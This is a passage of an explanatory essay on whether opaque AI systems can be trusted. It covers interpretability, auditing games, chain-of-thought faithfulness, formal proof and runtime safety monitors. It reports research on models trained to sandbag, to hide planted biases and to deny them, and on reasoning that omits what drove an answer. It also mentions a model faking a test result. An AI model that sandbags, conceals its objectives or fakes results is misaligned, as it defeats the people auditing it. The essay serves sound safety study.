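If people keep the opaque model, they can estimate which parts of an input affected its output. A saliency map, for example, shades the areas of an X-ray that seem to have influenced a diagnosis most. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that people usually have no correct explanation to compare the map with. They can check whether several methods agree, but all of them may give the same wrong explanation. Schuster and Boge therefore want each method to first show that it explains relevantly similar cases consistently, though this isn't enough by itself either.

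They also describe a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which is too complex for anyone to understand, and every simplification leaves something out. An inspector of a relay circuit doesn't face this trade-off, because the circuit's complete description is short enough to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) warns that fragile methods can create a false sense of security.

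### Features and circuits

Some researchers try to read a language model's computation directly. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the list as a combination of a few patterns, called *features*, from a very large set. The researchers, or often an AI model, then give each feature a label, such as "AI regulation", based on the texts in which it is active.

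In *circuit tracing*, researchers estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, then remove the weak connections. The result is an *attribution graph*, a map of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one response. Researchers can test the map by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published results from using this method on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison (2025) describes one finding, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. If the prompt asks for the opposite of "small", for example, the model seems to reach the idea of largeness in much the same way in each language. This is a real discovery about how the model works, which researchers could not have established from its answers alone.

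But the researchers found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes. Each graph also covers only one prompt. A regulator would not accept two-of-four voting logic if the inspector could explain only four of its sixteen input combinations, and a language model has vastly more possible inputs.

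### Looking for planted faults

People may not need to understand a whole model if they can find the dangerous part. Researchers test this ability with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. In a 2025 game, three of four teams found the hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Investigators received five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the other three only had odd habits designed to confuse the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two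 right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, though five models are too few to establish a success rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what the behaviour was. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

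The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The tool had another AI write many varied text openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with only one of the four kinds of model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Change in success with internal tools |
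|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Copying answers that revealed nothing | Up 6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Copying answers that revealed nothing | Almost none |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Training that also penalised confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Training that also penalised confessions | Down 3.8 points |

Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. In one set of 16 runs, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation once by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. But another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other runs, the agent had the right clue but did not know how to interpret it.

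In these experiments, a marker who knew the answer picked out the correct guess from the agent's ten. A real auditor would not have that help. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

Success also depends on how the fault got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to plant three harmless habits in models, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then used *activation oracles*, AI models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

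The oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time when researchers had trained the habit into the model directly, 16.3% when the model had learned it from another model's outputs, and 10.8% when researchers had worked it into a normal stage of the model's training. The last case is probably closest to how a real fault would arise. Results from the Jacobian lens, a 2026 technique by Gurnee and colleagues for translating activations into words, also varied widely with the training method.

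These models were tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The variation matters more than the exact figures, because an auditor who doesn't know how a fault arose can't say how likely the tools are to find it. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a copy that lacked the habit, and a real model may have no such copy.

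### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines strange behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving a function's output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names were apparently the cause.

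They collected thousands of cases like this by changing prompts and measuring what happened. Then they gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. The agent could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and agents from three companies.

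The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find than natural ones because they leave traces that don't fit the context. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, for example, that word may show up in its activations when nothing in the conversation suggests it. The cause of a natural fault is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name "max", so it doesn't stand out from everything else the model is processing.

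The test excluded methods that alter the model's internals, because those come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs an interpretability tool for a question that a simple change of wording can answer. People need the tools most when no such experiment is available, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. But they have little reason to trust the tools in those cases if the tools fail on questions with known answers.

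### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is in ordinary language, so it is far easier for people to read than activations. Readers still need to know whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often did not mention the hints they had used. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts without added hints.

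Training can improve faithfulness, but perhaps only for the kind of question used in training. Hase and Potts developed a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints, but by only 2 points on a more general set.

Researchers use the word *monitorability* for how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its GPT-6 Astra model.

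A model's written reasoning is much better evidence that it misbehaved than that it behaved well. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, the reader has good reason to reject its work. The reader learns much less from reasoning that looks harmless, because the model may have left out what mattered.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation helps an operator only if it lets them tell right answers from wrong ones. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues compared people who received an AI system's recommendations with and without explanations. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reports that the explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of the person and the AI.

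An invented example shows how an explanation can be persuasive without being helpful. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| What people see | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60 | 10 | 14% |
| A persuasive explanation | 72 | 16 | 18% |
| An explanation they can check | 72 | 4 | 5% |

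Both explanations lead people to accept 12 more right answers. With the persuasive one, they also accept six more wrong answers.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let the user verify the answer. Later experiments, which Lumbroso summarises, mostly fit this claim. In 2023, some of Bansal's co-authors found that people did no better when they saw scores for how much each part of the input had mattered. People made better decisions when they saw similar examples, which they could compare with the case they were deciding. In 2025, Kim and colleagues studied explanations from language models. These again made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

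Lumbroso gives the example of a coding agent that chooses between two versions of a file. It might report only that it kept the newer one. If it adds that the older version still refers to something the programmers have removed, a reviewer can open the file and check. If the agent invented this reason, the check may expose it.

Such an explanation helps because it lets a reviewer check the answer for errors before anyone acts on it. It would help just as much if it did not reflect how the model reached its choice. Checking one answer is not the same as inspecting the system, so the reviewer will have to check the next answer too. An operator who has two minutes to respond to several alarms may not have time to check even one answer.

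### Is knowing the mechanism enough to decide?

Konrad and colleagues think people ask too much of interpretability. They use the term *open-box fallacy* for treating knowledge of a system's mechanism as the deciding condition for using it. They argue that people don't need this knowledge if they can check the outputs independently, and that the knowledge isn't enough if nobody monitors the system, takes responsibility for it or can withdraw it. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on examinations, supervised practice and results, without a theory of how surgeons' brains work.

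They would also approve particular uses rather than whole models, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment with management consultants, AI improved performance on many tasks, but consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly.

Like Lange, Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that AI systems often give no sign when a task is beyond their ability. A hospital may therefore get less warning from an AI system than from a surgeon, which weakens the comparison between them.

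Konrad and colleagues also cite a medical study by Basu and colleagues, who found a 53-point gap between how well hazards could be detected from a model's internal activity and from its output. Information about a danger was often present inside the model but did not reach its answer. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. The same result also supports looking inside, because a doctor who learns that a hazard was detected in the model's internal activity but is missing from its answer has a good reason not to act on that answer, even if nobody can correct the model.

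The best reply to Konrad and colleagues is that a partial view may still reveal a fault serious enough to rule a system out. A hospital that discovered its pneumonia network rated asthma patients as low-risk would know not to send patients home on its advice, even if nobody understood the rest of the network. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that without interpretability nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should be allowed to see models' internals, because models increasingly recognise tests.

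Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is probably the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, but they argue that it should not decide every case. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI safety, calls interpretability necessary but not yet sufficient where the consequences are serious. The two sides disagree less than the phrase "open-box fallacy" suggests. Most interpretability methods also require direct access to a model's parameters and activations, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet will not normally have.

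### Finding a fault and ruling one out

An auditor who finds a fault can often prove it. In the runs where a sparse autoencoder pointed to AI regulation, the agent questioned the model on that topic until the bias appeared in its answers. Those answers showed the bias regardless of how reliable the autoencoder was.

How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault depends on how reliable the tools are. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have a fault, and the audit passes 84 of them along with the 800 sound models. A model that passes therefore has an 84 in 884 chance of a serious fault, or about 9.5%. If the audit finds only 16.3% of faults, the chance is about 17%, only slightly lower than the 20% before the audit.

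Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on detection rates for planted faults. Auditors don't know the rate for faults that arise naturally, and Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest it could be much lower. Repeating the audit with the same tools may not help, since they may miss the same faults each time.

Better tools would raise the detection rate, but even a high rate wouldn't show that every part of a network had been examined. Someone could understand a quarter of a network perfectly and know nothing about the part that contains the fault. An engineer who has traced every wire in the two-of-four vote knows that no part is left unexamined. To have the same assurance about a network, people would need a statement that holds for every possible input. Some researchers hope to use interpretability findings to prove such statements mathematically.

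## Can formal proof do the work of inspection?

A *formal proof* is a mathematical demonstration that a system or an output meets a specification, and a machine usually checks it. One proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, the sum of any two even numbers is even, because 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). If someone could prove that a neural network never gives a certain dangerous output, nobody would need to follow its arithmetic or test every input.

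A formal proof can be about a system or about one of its outputs. A proof about a collision-avoidance network covers all the advice the network could give, but only for the property somebody chose to prove. A proof of a theorem covers only that theorem, but readers can accept it without knowing anything about the person or program that wrote it.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It tracks a nearby aircraft and advises the drone to turn gently or sharply, or reports no conflict. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and has 300 internal units.

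Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total on if it is positive, or outputs zero if it isn't. For all inputs that turn the same units on and off, the network does only simple linear arithmetic, so a program can check those inputs together. The inspectors at Darlington grouped readings into the rows of a table for the same reason. But 300 units that can each be on or off give 2^300 combinations, a number 91 digits long.

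In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that avoids most of these combinations by splitting a unit into "on" and "off" only when it has to. One property they checked was that a network should never report that there is no conflict when an aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. The solver proved this for all 42 networks they checked, in about eight hours altogether. For another property, it found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice. In a few cases it ran out of time.

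A proof of this kind assumes the sensor readings are correct. It may also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding could make an image network change its answer on inputs where a verifier had ruled out any change.

The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only one piece of advice at a time, but a drone receives many in a row. Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly and another aircraft that flew straight, but they still found encounters that ended in a collision. The earlier proofs were correct, but nobody had proved that the system would do its job of keeping the drone from hitting the other aircraft.

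### What current verifiers can handle

Teams compare their verification tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The tool α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It starts with a range of inputs and calculates a range for each unit in the network, layer by layer, through to the output. If the whole output range is safe, the proof is finished.

These ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 reaches a unit by two routes, once added and once subtracted. The true total is always 0, but a tool that treats the routes separately can only bound it between −1 and 1. The tool then has to split the problem into smaller cases and try again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units.

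The competition's problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It is far larger than ACAS Xu, but the property to be proved is much narrower. The tool has to show that no small change to one particular picture would alter its label, so a separate proof is needed for each picture. The transformers in the competition, which use the same basic design as large language models, have had fewer than 100,000 parameters.

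A verifier is a complicated program that can contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks with known counterexamples hidden in them, and found that some well-established verifiers wrongly declared these networks safe. Some tools now produce a proof that a simpler program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

Interpretability might reduce the computation needed to prove things about larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists, and a computer can prove how accurate the model is by running it on every one. With ten numbers, there are about 10^18 lists, which is too many for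 this method to be practical.

The researchers worked out how the models found the largest number in a list. Roughly, a model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. They used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy without running the model on every list. To do this, they showed that the attention is strong enough and that nothing else in the model can outweigh it. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and a more accurate explanation let them prove a higher minimum.

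However, an explanation never accounts for every parameter exactly, and a proof must allow for what is left out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each between −0.01 and 0.01. They mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.06. But unless someone can show that they cancel, the proof must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer's score is 0.5 higher than the next one's, the model nearly always gets it right, but the proof fails.

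Larger models have more of these leftovers, and each layer can magnify the errors from the layer before. Gross and colleagues call this buildup of unexplained noise a key obstacle. Researchers can avoid it by calculating the leftovers exactly, but that makes the proof longer again. A nearly complete explanation of the model would also help, but circuit tracing is far from providing one for a large language model.

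### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems that people can prove safe. This requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Others can then check the proof.

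Engineers already base a trip's setpoint on a model of the plant in much the same way. How hard this is to do for an AI system depends on the system's job, as two invented cases show.

| Part | AI that adjusts pressure in a reactor | AI assistant that can use the internet |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for water, steam, pumps and valves | All the people, companies and computers it might affect |
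| Safety specification | Pressure stays below a stated limit | Nobody comes to harm |
| What a verifier would have to prove | Every action it can take keeps the pressure below the limit | Unclear, because nobody has defined harm precisely enough |

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, use AI to help produce the models and proofs, and test the results in areas such as running electricity grids.

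Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so at best it covers an approximation of what will happen. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI system helping someone design a dangerous virus, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, people would need to measure the starting conditions accurately and keep inspecting the equipment to check that it still matched the description in the proof.

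Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can state how uncertain they are and leave a margin, as they do for a setpoint. This works if they know roughly how wrong the model could be. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an accident is 1 in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model omits something important. The proof then supports only the claim that the overall chance of an accident is at most about 1 in 100, and a better proof would hardly change this.

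Another reply is that nobody needs to define harm in general. The specification for a pressure trip gives only a number that engineers have connected with a ruptured coolant system. An AI system that runs an electricity grid could similarly have limits on voltage and frequency. This is a good answer for a system that can act only through a few known controls, but it doesn't help much with a general assistant, whose users want it to do things that nobody has listed in advance.

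Supporters also expect AI to write much of the world model and specification. That could save a lot of work, but someone would still have to confirm that the model describes the real plant and that the specification rules out the accidents people care about. The logic that delayed the brakes at Warsaw, for example, met its specification. Dickson's objection therefore seems right for proofs that a general-purpose AI system is safe, but it doesn't rule out useful proofs about narrow systems in well-understood surroundings.

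### Accepting a theorem without trusting its author

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because theorems aren't about sensors, weather or people. An author can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small part of the Lean software, the *kernel*, then checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Independent programmers have written other checkers that can check the same proofs.

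The kernel applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a professor, a beginner or an AI system. An AI system might have found the proof by a route nobody can follow, or after a thousand bad guesses, but that doesn't affect whether the steps are valid. The chain of support that Durán and Formanek could not finish can nearly end with the kernel, because it checks every proof and is short enough for specialists to read.

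The reader still has to check that the finished proof contains no gaps or unexpected assumptions, because Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" and add assumptions of their own. Software can report both. The reader must also check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the author claims. If an author defined "prime" so that it included every odd number, Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime.

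Formal proof can save a lot of reading. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published 249 pages containing ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of another release of AI-written results, in which the statements that people had to check were a small fraction of the formal proof.

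An AI system can also write a rule for people to use, and a program can check the rule before anyone relies on it. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for rules that pick out possibly harmful genetic variants. One rule has 21 steps and narrows 5.6 million variants to 55, and a person can see which step decided each case. The software also rejects a rule that uses the wrong kind of evidence, such as data about a whole gene where the step requires data about one variant. Passing this check doesn't prove that a rule is medically right, but doctors can read and question the rule even if an opaque system wrote it.

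### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of results, written mostly by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and promised more. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory*.

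The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on its construction. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he was mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Those failures would help in estimating how reliable the model is, but a result that Lean has checked is equally sound however many attempts it took.

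When a result has no Lean version, readers have to follow the argument themselves, which is often hard. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check.

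Another way to check the written arguments is to have AI systems review them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. In another case, twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof about elliptic curves. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft.

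These reviews are useful for finding mistakes, but twelve clean reviews are evidence of correctness rather than proof, and the reviewers may all miss the same kind of mistake. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, rather than estimating whether the proof looks right, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and did not publish it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Nobody else could check the proof, so they had to rely on OpenAI and the committee.

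### Does the formal statement mean what the author meant?

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant, and even careful people often get this wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then checked the translations and found errors in 11 of them. In 7 other cases, the models found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

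A statement can also be correct but leave out part of the claim. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts gives a counterexample to a conjecture in algebra by Kaplansky. If the construction is right, it would also settle a separate question by providing a group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that finite sets of permutations cannot approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, notes that the Lean statement doesn't include this second claim. A reader who knew only that the paper had a Lean proof could easily assume that the proof covered both claims.

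Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof beside it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately bad proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. They asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into a Lean proof. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is sound even though the written argument is wrong.

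They found similar differences in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in a finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find it, and formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code:

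| Step | In the paper | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding the solution of an auxiliary equation | Uses four extra derivatives of the input | Uses five, so the result is weaker |
| Bounding an effect of pressure | The bound depends on one measure of the velocity difference | The bound also depends on a second measure, and the argument is different |

They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean version after checking its statement. But Lean has checked only the weaker bound, so people can't rely on it if their own work uses the paper's bound with four derivatives.

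Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing and so guarantee a faithful translation. People can still carefully check one statement, just as engineers can check the two-of-four vote even though there is no general method for checking all software.

### Do proofs change what users do?

A proof helps someone decide whether to rely on a system only if they understand what the proof covers. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to a financial adviser. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second group read that a testing agency had certified the AI adviser, and a third that it had been mathematically proven to work correctly. A fourth group got a certified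 human adviser.

| AI adviser | Average trust, out of 5 | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The sums varied so much from person to person that the €15,000 gap between the medians could easily be chance. Tausch and colleagues suggest that proof may influence behaviour without people noticing, but they would need a clearer result to support this. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to think hard about the proof.

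People who read about the proof had a stronger sense that they understood the adviser than people who had no information, and the difference was significant. But the description of the proof hardly explained how the adviser worked. If a proof makes people feel they understand a system when they don't, they may rely on the system for things that nobody has proved.

The participants then learned that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. They rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though the researchers had told them the market was partly responsible. This one result affected their opinion far more than the news of a proof had.

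A proof could have shown, for example, that such an adviser always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk. That would have been useful, but a portfolio that meets the program's definition of low risk can still lose money. A customer who sees only the word "proven" can't tell whether the proof concerns the choice of portfolio or its future value.

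## Can a simple checked mechanism make an opaque one safe to rely on?

If nobody can prove that a complex system is safe, a simpler device may still stop it from doing harm. Radiotherapy machines traditionally had interlocks for this purpose. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, which went on sale in late 1982, it left many of them out and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*.

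The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which hit a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive far too much radiation. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on its software.

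On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction typed during that time. As a result, one part of the program kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable into position for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. In April, the same fault caused a fatal overdose in another patient at the same centre.

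The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found it. Fuses and breakers on his machine tripped as often as three times a week when new students started using it, then not for months. He worked out that the students were triggering the fault by editing their entries in unusual ways. The protective circuits then kept the beam off, so the fault only blew fuses.

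The Therac-20's interlocks had protected patients, but they had also hidden how dangerous the software was. The machine's good record depended on both the program and the interlocks, yet AECL reused some of the program without the interlocks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and, with no justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^-11. AECL added hardware safeguards only after the accidents.

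Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system, not of the software in it. A machine can therefore be safe even if its software has faults, and software with a good record can become dangerous when it is used in a new machine.

### How runtime assurance works

In *runtime assurance*, a simple checked mechanism can block or replace the actions of a complex unchecked one. In the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, a monitor tests its proposed actions, and a simple, verified controller serves as a fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for vehicles, drones and robots that use large AI models.

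The monitor calculates where each proposed action would leave the machine and checks whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse robot at 4 metres a second towards a wall 7 metres away. The system chooses a new action every half second. The fallback is to brake, which slows the robot by 2 metres a second every second, and a stationary robot is in a safe state. Stopping from a speed of v metres a second takes v²/4 metres.

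| Proposed action for the next half second | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 0.5 m/s | 2.1 m | 4.5 m/s | 5.1 m | 7.2 m | Blocked |
| Keep the same speed | 2.0 m | 4.0 m/s | 4.0 m | 6.0 m | Allowed |
| Slow down by 0.5 m/s | 1.9 m | 3.5 m/s | 3.1 m | 4.9 m | Allowed |

If the robot keeps its speed, the wall is 5 metres away half a second later. Keeping that speed for another half second and then braking would take 6 metres, so the monitor would block that choice and brake immediately, and the robot would stop 1 metre from the wall. The monitor has to act while the robot still has room to stop.

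This monitor needs the distance, the speed, the proposed action and some basic physics. An engineer can check it without knowing why the AI wanted to speed up.

*Shielding* applies the same idea to AI systems that learn by trial and error. A shield determines which actions are safe in the current situation and blocks all others. With a shield, the robot could experiment with different routes without hitting the wall.

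### How much protection does the simple channel add?

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calculates the reliability of systems like the one at Sizewell B, where a hard-wired system backs up the computers. Either the complex channel (A) or the simple channel (B) can shut the plant down. Channel A has a probability p_A of failing on demand. Channel B has a probability p_B of being imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one possible demand.

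| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works on this demand | Safe | Safe |
| A fails on this demand | Safe, because B acts | The plant may be unprotected |

The system can fail only in the bottom right-hand case. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B always fails when A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

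We can multiply the two probabilities because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B has a fault does not change the probability that A will fail on a given demand. So the probability of system failure is at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the limit is 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

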